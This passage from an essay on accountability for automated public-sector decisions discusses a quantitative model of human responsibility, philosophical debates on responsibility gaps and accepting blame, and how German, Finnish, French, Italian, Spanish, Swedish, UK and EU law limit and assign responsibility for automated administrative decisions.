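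### Measuring a person's share

An agency may want to know how much its officials really contribute to automated decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate this. They ask how uncertain the final outcome remains once we know what the machine produced. For a system that gives an official a single recommendation, the formula is:

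$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final outcome. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which for outcomes with probabilities *p* is:

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. A share of 0 means the recommendation determines the outcome, and a share of 1 means the outcome is independent of it.

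Suppose the benefit software recommends payment in half of all cases and refusal in the other half. The caseworker reverses one recommendation in 100, equally often in each direction. Half of the final outcomes are still payments, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the outcome agrees with it with probability 0.99 and differs with probability 0.01:

$$H(Z \mid Y) = -(0.99 \log_2 0.99 + 0.01 \log_2 0.01) \approx 0.081$$

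Her share is therefore about 0.08. It is larger than the 1% of cases she changes because rare events contribute disproportionately to uncertainty. If she reversed one case in ten, her share would be about 0.47.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The operator in this model can override the machine every time, so the right to override does not guarantee much influence. The share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it.

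These results are calculations that assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. The model also ignores the time that decisions take, which matters to a caseworker with two minutes per file. But its lesson that people contribute more when they have information the machine lacks still applies to agencies. A caseworker who sees only the software's data has little to add, but if she telephones the claimant, she can learn about the brother. Her values matter too, since in the model an operator who weighs the possible errors very differently from the designers relies less on the machine, even if it is much better at the task.

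The share measures causal contribution, not moral responsibility. A caseworker who ignored every recommendation and tossed a coin would get a share of 1. One who carefully investigated every case and found that the software was always right would get 0, and so would one who reversed every recommendation, because in both cases the outcome could be predicted from the software's output. The formula does not account for whether people had good reasons for what they did. It also treats the software as fixed, so it leaves out the analyst who wrote the address check and the manager who bought it.

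Douer and Meyer draw this distinction themselves, and they worry that operators may be blamed for results they hardly influenced. A very low share is therefore a reason for an agency to investigate whether its officials can do the job it has given them, although a high share doesn't prove that they can.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Several philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because being in command of the weapons can give them enough control. Sebastian Köhler and his co-authors think our everyday concepts of responsibility can already deal with harm caused by new technology. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, so when nobody meets the conditions for one form, people may still be responsible in another.

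Matthias's own examples give the sceptics some support. The manufacturer of the learning lift could not foresee that the executive would miss his meeting, but it could foresee that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In the cancer example, the programmer chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm. A sceptic can reply that the programmer is responsible for the choice and has a good defence of it, so there is still someone to ask.

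The sceptics are probably right about blame for most government systems. Somebody in the agency decided to use the software, and if that person took an unreasonable risk, they are responsible. If nobody took an unreasonable risk, the harm may be an accident, and the state can pay compensation without blaming anyone. Defenders of the principle should therefore not claim that automation beyond the limit always leaves nobody responsible.

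But the principle is mainly about answerability, and the woman who lost her housing benefit needs someone who can tell her why the payments stopped and get them restored. The head of the agency may be unable to do either, even if she is fully responsible for introducing the software and resigns over it. Somebody is then at fault, but nobody can answer to the woman. If the sceptics are right, the head has a stronger reason to respect the principle's limit on automation, because she cannot expect the software's unpredictability to excuse her.

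Having a responsibility is different from being able to discharge it. The caseworker may have a duty to check all 210 cases but have time for only 21, and the agency has to change her workload, or the task it gives the software, before she can answer for the rest. A sceptic could overlook this difference and object that responsibility is so flexible that an agency can always find someone who meets the ability condition, which would make the limit on automation meaningless.

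## What counts as being willing to take responsibility, and who must be willing?

An agency that wants to launch a system can nearly always find someone to approve it. A deputy director may want a promotion, or a junior official may sign whatever her manager puts in front of her. If such approval were enough, the willingness condition would rarely stop an agency from automating. The condition therefore depends on what it takes to accept responsibility and whose acceptance counts.

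### Can people take on responsibility by choice?

People usually become responsible for something by doing it. The idea that they could also become responsible for a machine by agreeing to answer for it comes from a debate about weapons. In 2007, Robert Sparrow, who co-wrote *The Testimony Gap*, imagined a military robot that chooses its own goals and attacks a platoon that is clearly surrendering. He argued that it would be irrational to blame the robot, because it cannot suffer, and unfair to blame a commander who had no control over its choice. He concluded that nobody would be responsible, so armies should not use such robots.

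Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree that somebody must be responsible but think Sparrow missed an option. A president or general could accept in advance all blame and punishment for what the robots do. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, requires no causal link between her and the killings. They compare it to the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because speakers agree on it. Similarly, a ship's captain takes the blame for the officers under her because that is part of the post she accepted. In exchange, the president gets the prestige of her office and credit for anything the robots do well.

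Champagne and Tonkens distinguish accepting responsibility for robotic weapons from scapegoating by requiring that the person know what she is agreeing to and that nobody force her. If someone forces her, they hold that she is not liable and that the person who forced her arguably is. They do not endorse the weapons, but they argue that nobody should deploy them unless someone is willing to accept the responsibility. The willingness condition applies the same rule to benefits software and parking fines. But Champagne and Tonkens do not also require ability, since they let a president accept blame for machines that she can neither predict nor control.

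Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that nobody can take on blame by declaration. To blame a commander is to say that she was at fault. Her earlier declaration can't put her at fault if she took every precaution and had good reason to use the weapon, and if she was careless, she is to blame with or without it. Kiener adds that people cannot make themselves fitting objects of hatred by announcing that they deserve it. He thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender.

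Criminal law includes strict liability offences, for which a prosecutor need not prove fault. Kiener gives three reasons why these are a bad model for the commander. They are mostly minor, they carry little stigma, and they put the burden of a dangerous activity on whoever gains most from it. Massacring people who have surrendered is serious and carries stigma, and the commander is not the one who gains most from the robots.

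These reasons are much weaker when the agency pays and no official is punished. If a benefits agency has to make up every payment it wrongly stops, without proof of fault, no one is made a criminal, and the cost falls on the body that saved money by automating. So even if officials cannot make themselves guilty by agreeing to it, a state can accept strict financial liability.

Kiener thinks people can choose to be answerable. Someone can make herself answerable for what a machine did by saying that she takes this on, either beforehand or after the harm has happened, just as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He accepts that this closes only the gap in answerability, and perhaps not all of it. His view suits the principle, which is mainly about answerability. But a declaration gives an official only the duty to answer, so if nobody can explain the program to her,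 she will owe the public answers she can't give.

### A virtue or a duty?

Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), describes a virtue that has no name. People who have it are ready to answer for the consequences of their actions, including some that were not their fault. A guest who accidentally breaks a vase, for instance, offers to replace it. A guest who instead explains that she was not negligent may be right, but something is missing in her attitude. This trait is attractive in an official, but it is too much like generosity to base a government rule on, because a claimant should not have to hope for a generous official.

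In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), David Enoch uses the "penumbra" of a person's agency to describe things that are close to what she does but outside her control, such as the harm a careful driver causes by accident. In his view, the driver is not responsible for that harm until she takes responsibility for it, but she may have a duty to do so.

In *Ways to Be Blameworthy* (2019), Elinor Mason argues that people should sometimes own up to wrongs they did inadvertently, and that doing so opens them to a kind of blame. This conflicts with Kiener's claim that blame always requires fault. But Mason's argument is based on what people in personal relationships owe each other, and a claimant has no such relationship with a benefits office.

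Enoch's view fits public office best. It also resolves an apparent contradiction in the willingness condition: acceptance means little unless the person was free to refuse, yet it would be intolerable for the head of an agency to refuse to answer for a system that has just stopped a thousand pensions. She should be free to refuse before the launch, and if she does, the agency may not deploy the system unless another suitable person accepts. After the launch, the system's mistakes are in the penumbra of her personal agency, and she has a duty to answer for them however much she regrets having agreed.

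### Volunteers who should not count

Someone who willingly accepts responsibility can still be a scapegoat. Suppose an agency appoints a "responsible officer for AI" who is a year from retirement. She accepts responsibility for every system, knowing the risks, and resigns after the first disaster. Her consent makes the arrangement fairer to her, but it doesn't help the victims, who still haven't been told why the system failed. The people who chose and designed the system carry on as before.

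Consent may also be a condition of employment. Champagne and Tonkens deliberately make it one for high command, because they want no one to hold such a post without accepting blame for the robots. This is reasonable for a president, who could have chosen not to stand. A caseworker who must tick a box accepting responsibility for the software's decisions, or lose her job, has much less choice. Champagne and Tonkens have a better idea for people lower down, which is to let front-line soldiers formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots and so do not accept a share of the responsibility. A caseworker could similarly put on file that she has two minutes for each case and does not vouch for the results.

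The opposite problem is an official who is too willing. Champagne and Tonkens expect a person who faces punishment to check the robots carefully and to refuse if she is unsure. They consider a cynic's objection that a new volunteer will come forward after each disaster, and reply that people learn from past events. But an official may learn only that she should leave early. Suppose a system has a fault with a 5% chance of coming to light each year. A minister who stays for two years has about a 10% chance of having to answer for it, but the chance that it comes to light during the ten years the system is in use is about 40%, so she has accepted responsibility for a risk four times as large as the one she faces. An agency can therefore infer very little about a system's safety from an official's eagerness to sign for it.

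### Testing an acceptance

These objections suggest six tests. An official's acceptance of responsibility is real only if:

1. She gave it before the system affected anyone. Even if Kiener is right that people can take responsibility afterwards, by then it is too late to limit what the agency automates.
2. She knew what the system does, how often it makes mistakes and whom the mistakes hurt.
3. She accepted responsibility for a particular system doing a particular task. A blank cheque deliberately fails this test. If the agency changes the system substantially or finds another use for it, she has to decide again.
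4. She could have refused without serious loss to herself, and her refusal would have held up the launch.
5. She will bear some cost if things go wrong, even if she has changed jobs. It need not be a punishment. Having to come back and explain herself to a parliamentary committee is also a cost.
6. She can stop the system, or make somebody else stop it.

Knowledge of the system and the power to stop it are part of being able to answer for it. They also matter for willingness, because people cannot agree to a risk they have not heard of, and someone who cannot stop a system has agreed only to bear the consequences of what it does.

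A signature on an approval form records which system an official accepted and when, but not whether she read the test results or could have refused. If the agency's managers have signed two hundred such forms and refused none, the signature is probably a formality. The form would be better evidence if it also stated the error rate she knew about and any conditions she set.

A job description is weaker evidence of willingness. It probably dates from before the agency bought the system, so having a job that includes "digital services" does not mean an official has accepted responsibility for a program that scores claimants for fraud. The job description can still give her a duty to look into the program and decide whether to accept that responsibility.

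A minister who takes full responsibility only after a failure is too late to meet the tests for willingness, and she often faces no consequences for saying it. If she told parliament before the launch which system she was accepting responsibility for, and at what error rate she would switch it off, her opponents could hold her to it.

A compensation fund makes errors costly for an agency, at least if the money comes from the agency's own budget. Compensation may also be the victims' most urgent need. But explaining a decision or stopping a program requires a person, so a fund can only supplement somebody's acceptance of responsibility.

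In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Calling Diella a minister suggests that the software itself would be responsible, although software cannot answer to parliament. However, a presidential decree reportedly made Rama responsible for setting up and operating Diella. The decree does better on the tests than the publicity, because it names a system and a person who wanted the job and presumably can switch the system off.

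It is less clear that Rama's acceptance was informed, because his government gave few details at the time about how people would supervise the software. The consequences for him are also uncertain, because voters judge a prime minister on many things at once. A company that loses a tender needs someone who can explain why, and Rama passes the tests in practice only if his staff can get him that explanation.

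### Many hands

Most systems have no single author, which raises what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If he is right, the practical danger is that each responsible person relies on another to act, as the analyst and the caseworker did in the housing benefit case.

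An agency can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who answers for what. The five most likely candidates differ in what they know and what they can change:

| Who | Usually knows | Usually can change | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The claimant's circumstances, if she has time to ask | A single decision | The checks she had the time and training to make |
| Designer | How the software works and where it is weak | The program, within its specification | What he told the agency about it |
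| Vendor | The product and its record with other customers | The product | Explanations and repairs that the contract requires |
| Agency head | The agency's procedures, and the rest if she asks | Whether and how the agency uses the system | The whole system and the correction of its errors |
| Minister | The policy and the budget | The rules, the funding and often the head | The policy and the conditions in which the head works |

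In the UK, the Committee on Standards in Public Life came to a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020). The Committee advised the prime minister on ethical standards until the Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced it in October 2025. The Committee gave officials some accountability for the parts of a system they work on, but placed ultimate accountability with the senior leaders who choose to adopt the system. These leaders are at fault if they leave staff untrained, fail to have the data checked, or approve a system that officials cannot correct. In the Committee's view, project managers should oversee the system from end to end and evaluate it, while operators should check the data that goes in, watch for errors, and accept or reject recommendations.

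The Committee on Standards in Public Life also nearly stated the ability condition. It wrote that officials need both the knowledge and the power to make changes, "otherwise any designated responsibility is meaningless". It added that it would be unreasonable to hold operators accountable for accepting or rejecting a decision if they had not been suitably trained.

The agency head is the best person to answer for the whole system, because she is the most junior person who can change all the parts that matter. She can give caseworkers more time, demand explanations from the vendor and return the work to officials. She can rely on others for technical knowledge if she can follow their explanations.

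Even a willing vendor cannot replace her, because it does not answer to the public. It still has to accept a duty to explain its product. Companies told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that they could often make their software easier to explain, but that public bodies rarely asked. The Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024), a note of a meeting with outside experts, records a proposal for procurement: "If you cannot explain to us, you cannot sell to us". A small council has less bargaining power than a national government, so it may have to do without a product whose vendor refuses to explain it.

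Designers know most about a system's weaknesses but may never meet the people it affects. Participants in the seminar complained that software engineers, unlike doctors and lawyers, have no professional body to set their ethical standards. One suggestion was a duty of candour, perhaps a legal one, so that people could raise problems publicly and receive a response. This is the right sort of responsibility for designers, who can answer for whether they told a minister that the program confuses brothers with partners, but not for her decision to recover debts aggressively.

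Ministers sometimes want a system that the agency head does not. If the minister orders her to use it, she does not accept it freely. In the British civil service, a department's most senior official can object to a spending plan, for instance because it is poor value, and ask for a written direction. To go ahead, the minister must order the spending in writing and take over responsibility for the decision. Agencies could treat automation in the same way. The minister would then be the one accepting the system, and would have to be able to get it explained and corrected.

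One question for the seminar was how to monitor responsibility when a minister or agency head is replaced. It would be unfair to assume that a new head has accepted everything her predecessor signed, but treating her as having accepted nothing would be dangerous. A reasonable rule would make her answerable from her first day and give her a few months to examine each important system, after which she would have to accept it or withdraw it. Her predecessor would still have to explain why she approved it.

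### Who gets the blame?

These proposals concern who should answer, but in practice blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator takes the blame and that this protects the technology. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases public attention focused on mistakes by the operators or pilots, although the design of the controls and the automation had made those mistakes more likely. The caseworker with 210 decisions a day is in a similar position, because her approval appears on every file and an investigator looking for a human error will find hers first.

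In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, describes three kinds of strategy that people at the top use to avoid blame. Officials can influence how the public sees a failure, put somebody else formally in charge, or choose policies and procedures that leave them little to be blamed for. Automation can help with each. A minister can say that the computer made the mistake, an agency can point to its contractor, and a rigid program means that no official has to make an unpopular exception.

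The UK's 2020 school examination results are an example of the first method. Exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and an algorithm helped to determine A-level grades. After students protested, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". According to the note of a seminar held by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, the decision-makers had been told what the algorithm would do and chose to use it. It worked as intended, but they disowned it when the public disliked the outcome. This is one expert's interpretation, from a participant the note does not name. If it is correct, the decision-makers made an informed choice but were unwilling to answer for it once the public objected.

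Experiments give conflicting answers on whether people can escape blame by delegating to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could delegate a task that might harm others. They escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the idea on public officials in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). In two survey experiments with American respondents, a judge either followed an algorithm's advice or did not. The researchers did not find the shift in blame they were looking for in either case, and an algorithm's advice had no significantly different effect from advice from other sources. But respondents blamed the judge more if they thought he was abdicating his responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

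The two results are compatible, because the judge still made the decision himself, while the people in the laboratory had handed theirs over. This may suggest that officials are more likely to escape blame under full automation than when software only advises them. However, neither experiment studied real officials after a real failure, when lawyers, journalists and party loyalties also affect who gets the blame. An agency should therefore record who is responsible before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the public to blame the right person.

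### Sanctions or learning?

The tests require that failure have some bad consequence for the responsible person, but the wrong kind of consequence can make systems more dangerous. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, argues that an organisation learns very little from prosecuting people for honest mistakes. An accident in a complex system usually has many causes, all of which were needed to produce it, while a trial concentrates on one or two people. Prosecution also gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. Jeffcott and colleagues found in a 2006 study of British train companies that a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors. Almost all the staff said they needed a confidential way to report them.

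Dekker and the philosopher Hugh Breakey recommend what safety researchers call a just culture, in which people are still expected to account for a failure by explaining it, repairing the harm and helping to prevent the next one. European aviation law has adopted part of this idea. Under a 2014 regulation, airline staff who report an incident are protected from penalties based on their report, unless they acted wilfully or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk.

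There is a good case for this approach in automated administration. The same coding error can affect thousands of people before anyone appeals, so an agency benefits greatly if an analyst reports it on the first day. Other agencies may use the same software and need the warning too. But an analyst who expects to be prosecuted, as he might in Finland, where officials can be criminally liable for their work, may say nothing.

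Agencies cannot simply copy the airlines, though. Aviation has had reporting systems and independent investigators for decades, and most benefits offices have neither. More importantly, an airline does not exercise public power over its passengers. When the state wrongly takes someone's income, that person is entitled to have a court or a parliament hold it to account, even if the officials have already learned from the mistake.

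The two aims are compatible if the consequences for the official depend on what she did. She always has to explain the error and help put it right, which takes time and may be embarrassing. She should be punished for hiding the error, ignoring an obvious danger or accepting a system she had not tried to understand, but not for a mistake a careful person could have made. This also answers Kiener's objection to blank cheques, because punishment would still require fault.

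### What would make officials willing?

The Committee on Standards in Public Life held a seminar on what assurances office holders need to be "comfortably accountable" for decisions that AI makes or informs. The seminar note does not attribute views to named participants, so it is a collection of expert opinions rather than findings. The word "comfortably" could also mislead, because a minister may feel comfortable just from having a good press office and a contractor to blame. Assurances should instead make officials confident that they will have a true answer when someone asks about a decision.

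To take responsibility for an AI system, an official first has to know that her agency is using it. Participants doubted that the government knew everywhere its departments and suppliers were already using AI, and some software comes with AI built in. They suggested a register of uses rather than products, because a tool bought for one job may end up doing another. A register of uses also matches the requirement that an official accept a particular system for a particular task.

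The official also needs colleagues who understand the technology. Participants worried that the people who commission systems often do not know what they are doing, and that the engineers know only part of it. They wanted more expertise inside the civil service, because an agency that always contracts out depends on the vendor to maintain its systems and tell it what is wrong with them.

Training staff on the current system may not be enough. Trainees in law, audit and surgery used to develop their judgement by doing routine work, which AI is now taking over. If the same happens in government, an agency with plenty of experienced people who can vouch for its system today may have nobody in fifteen years who has ever decided a case without it. Luhmann's pension insurers had a similar problem in the 1960s. An agency head who wants to keep answering for a system therefore has good reason to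 have people decide some of the cases.

Officials who cannot get these assurances should refuse, and an agency can learn from their refusals. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking military commanders in advance whether they would accept responsibility for autonomous robots, and think the answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development. An agency could ask its own managers the same question about a system before signing a contract for it. A manager who says no can usually explain what is missing, such as test results, staff or a way to switch the system off, and the agency can supply these much more cheaply before it closes the old office.

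## Which laws already set such a limit?

Many governments limit automation for reasons related to this principle, but no country seems to have enacted it as a whole. Some allow automation only for certain kinds of decision. Others require an agency to control its software, to name somebody who answers for it, or to get senior approval and human oversight for its riskier systems. None of the laws, rulings and guidelines below requires an agency to ask its managers whether they are willing and able to answer for what it automates.

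### The European starting point

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both companies and public bodies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law permits with suitable safeguards. Agencies can rarely rely on contract or consent, because a benefits claimant has no contract with the agency and can hardly refuse consent if she needs the money. National parliaments therefore largely decide what their agencies may automate.

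Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, an agency can't avoid the article by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande* (2022), the bill behind Finland's reform, quotes this guidance. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without really influencing the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The decisions of the Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's student grants would probably also count as solely automated.

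Article 22 of the GDPR protects people affected by automated decisions but contains little about who must answer to them. The GDPR's preamble lists a right to human intervention among the safeguards, which presupposes an official who is able to intervene. But for decisions that national law permits, this right appears only in the preamble, and Finnish lawyers disagreed about how binding that makes it. The article therefore covers a small part of the requirement that people be able to answer for what is automated, and none of the requirement that they be willing to.

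In 2025 the UK, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed the rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK has largely replaced a limit on automation with a duty to respond afterwards. This is a kind of answerability, but an agency can still launch a system that nobody there understands, and discover only when the first person complains that its officials can't explain the decision.

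### Decisions that leave nothing to weigh

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits this and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has a margin of assessment when the courts largely accept its judgement on how a vague legal term applies, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. The section binds federal agencies, and most German states have a similar rule. Tax and social security offices have separate rules that allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

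A companion rule in section 24 requires the agency to take into account any fact a person reports that matters in her case and that the automatic procedure would miss. Suppose the woman who lost her housing benefit had written on the form that the man at her address was her brother. Under a rule like this, the agency would have had to consider her note even if the program had no field for it.

Section 35a makes it easier for officials to be able to answer for automated decisions, because it limits full automation to results that an official could work out by hand. But it doesn't require anyone at the agency to be able to do so, and an office could comply while using a thirty-year-old program that none of its staff can read. The section also applies only to decisions made without any human step, so an official with wide discretion may still follow a computer's recommendation. Because it is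 an ordinary statute, parliament can make exceptions to it in later statutes.

### Finland: who is the responsible official?

Finland has gone furthest in making official responsibility a condition of automation. Under section 118 of its constitution, officials answer personally for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone whose rights are violated or who suffers a loss through an official's unlawful act or neglect can demand the official's punishment and claim damages.

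Criminal liability applies only to human beings, so an agency cannot bear it on behalf of its staff. An official is liable only if she broke a duty deliberately or through negligence, and the law must define that duty precisely enough for her to foresee that breaking it would be a crime. Damages are easier to obtain. The public body must pay for an error in a decision even if nobody can trace it to an individual employee, and an official who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. Finnish claimants could therefore already get money for a computer's mistake, but they had no official who answered for it.

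Finland's tax administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, had been automating decisions for years without a law expressly allowing it. Four bills from 2018 and 2019 would have provided a legal basis in particular fields, including migration and patient insurance. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks whether bills comply with the constitution, found that the bills did not define precisely enough which decisions an agency could automate.

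The Committee's objections to the two migration bills come very close to the principle. In its opinion on the earlier bill, it held that indirect responsibility for the decisions was not enough, even if the experts who set the software's rules, and had the power and competence to change them, worked under official accountability. The later bill made the director-general of the immigration service responsible. The Committee called this arrangement imaginary and artificial because it was unclear which of the director-general's own acts a court could examine when the software decided without direct human control. It added that automated decision-making had to be carefully supervised and legally controllable, and that moving decisions to a computer must not make the constitution's rules on accountability meaningless.

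The Committee objected to a title without any duties attached, which is compatible with the view that the head of an agency is the best person to answer for a whole system. If a director-general has to approve the tests, set a tolerable error rate and stop the system when it exceeds that rate, a court can examine what she did or failed to do.

Parliament's deputy ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of official action, reached similar conclusions. The tax administration's internal rules gave a "process owner" general charge of instructions, planning and the division of work, which the deputy ombudsman found too vague to establish what the owner was liable for. Kela argued that it could always identify the responsible unit and official from its system documentation. The Chancellor replied that this could split responsibility into a chain so complicated that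 assigning it to anyone would be almost impossible. At worst, he thought, the accountability would be little more than an appearance. His objection applies to any agency that relies on good records alone to identify who is responsible.

The government then drafted a general law. In a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu describe the version that parliament enacted, which has applied since May 2023. It amends two acts. One governs what agencies may automate, and the other what they must do before automating it. The rules cover central and local government, and private bodies such as insurers when they perform public tasks.

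Software may decide a matter alone only if the agency has established in advance that the matter requires no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. In an example from the Finnish Government, a tax official judges whether a taxpayer's reasons justify a deduction and enters the answer, and the software then completes the assessment. Housing benefit could work the same way, with an official deciding whether someone is the claimant's partner and the computer calculating the payment.

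The German rule depends on whether the law gives the agency any latitude, while the Finnish rule depends on whether a particular type of case requires judgement. Finnish agencies can therefore automate typical cases even under a vague statute, provided their settled practice is to decide all such cases the same way. Automated decisions in Finland must follow rules that a person wrote beforehand, which excludes machine learning. According to the Finnish Government, methods based on probability make it harder to ensure that each decision is lawful. The Nordic Council of Ministers report adds that written rules help with accountability, because officials can know how the system works and documents can show who was responsible for it.

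Before an agency can use a system, it has to document the processing rules, ensure that they are lawful, and formally decide to deploy the system. The decision must describe how the people responsible for the system divide the work. The agency must control the system's quality before and during use, correct its defects and inform the public about it. It also has to tell people that software decided their case and give them a free way to challenge the result. A human must handle that challenge, except in some tax and customs matters.

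As proposed, the bill was more specific about who was responsible. It required the agency to make one employee responsible for testing and another for quality control, to record who changed a rule and when, and to keep that record for at least five years. Contractors could help with the technical work but could not take over these roles. Officials' criminal liability would extend to other public employees and to contractors' staff when they did such work. The Constitutional Law Committee accepted most of the rules on what agencies could automate, but it found the draft duties "unnecessarily obscure and detailed" and required the government to rewrite and simplify many of them and to drop some.

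The Finnish rules also partly reflect the willingness condition. In formal decisions, one official prepares and presents the matter and another decides it. Under the constitution, the presenting official is responsible for the outcome unless she records her dissent. The Finnish Government applied this rule to the decision to deploy a system, where the presenting official must make sure that the tests succeeded and that a plan for quality control exists. If she does not record her dissent, she accepts responsibility for that particular system before its launch, with the evidence available to her. If she does, she avoids responsibility, but the deciding official can still deploy the system.

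The Nordic Council of Ministers report points out weaknesses in the reform. A fault may result from several people's work, yet Finnish law recognises neither joint official accountability nor the accountability of an administration as a whole, so even careful documentation may not lead to one responsible person. The agency itself judges whether a matter needs individual consideration, and the board that examines the documentation has very little power to issue binding orders. An agency that wrongly treats a difficult question as routine might therefore keep doing so for years.

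The reform also may not have reduced automation much. Existing practice could continue if it met the new criteria, and the report concludes that the law legitimised the status quo. The tax administration was already using software to decide some claims for rectification, in which people ask an agency to correct its own decision. The general law forbids this, so parliament passed a separate law that allows it for tax and customs. Parliament heard 27 expert opinions on that law, compared with more than 60 on the general law. The constitutional doctrine seems to have influenced who answers for automated decisions more than how many decisions agencies automate.

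Since 2018, one line in section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has provided that one official may make a decision alone, several may make it jointly, or it may be automated. The section does not exclude discretion or machine learning, and it does not require an agency to name anyone. Swedish agencies must still act lawfully and impartially and give reasons. In theory, an agency can answer for its decisions as a body. The principle allows this if the agency can actually explain and correct them, but section 28 does not ensure that it can. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions in central government and concluded that they were efficient but that agencies' control and follow-up were deficient.

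### Command of the system

France bases its limit on what the agency must be able to explain. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, considered a data protection law that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but on the understanding that the agency must have command of the algorithm and any changes to it, and must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council inferred that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

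This is the clearest legal version of the ability condition, because an agency may not automate a decision it cannot explain. Matthias's self-adjusting lift would fail the test unless somebody approved each adjustment. If the agency used a fixed version of the system, the ban on self-revision would no longer apply. But the agency would still have to explain the result in detail, which may be impossible for a large neural network.

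The French law also bars an agency from basing a decision on an algorithm alone if it would have to keep the algorithm's workings secret, and it bars software from deciding an administrative appeal by itself. All these limits apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so the same self-revising program could still advise an official who has two minutes for each file. No particular person has to accept responsibility either, since the duty falls on whichever public body is in charge of the data processing.

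Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, came to a similar view in 2019 in cases brought by schoolteachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to allocate posts across the country, and some teachers were sent to distant provinces for reasons they could not discover. In judgment 2270, issued that April, the court held that an agency may use an algorithm only if people can find out who wrote it, how it works and what priorities it follows, and if a judge can review it fully. The court found the ministry's procedure defective simply because it was impossible to understand how the posts had been allocated, whether or not the allocation was otherwise correct.

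In judgment 8472 in December, the court added that the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power, and that this body must be able to verify whether the algorithm's choices and results are logical and lawful. It also required that somebody be able to check, confirm or reject the automatic decision. The court rejected trade secrecy as an excuse, because companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

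The December judgment permits agencies to automate decisions that the law does not fix completely, as long as they can verify the results. Section 35a would exclude such decisions in Germany. On this point the Italian approach is closer to the principle, which depends on what people can answer for rather than on the type of decision. It is also harder to apply, because a court can usually tell from a statute whether an official has discretion, but needs expert evidence to tell whether a ministry understands its software.

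### Naming who answers

Spanish law focuses on who is responsible. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers any act in an administrative procedure that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, without a public employee being directly involved. Before using such a system, the administration must establish which bodies have the authority to define its specifications, program it, maintain it, supervise it, control its quality and, where appropriate, audit it and its source code. It must also name the body that is considered responsible if somebody challenges the result.

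Under article 41, a claimant can tell which body to take to court, which was hard to discover in Finland before the reform. But the article does not limit what agencies may automate or require the responsible body to understand the system. An administration could also give each task to a different body, so the one that has to defend a decision in court might know nothing about the specifications and be unable to explain the decision.

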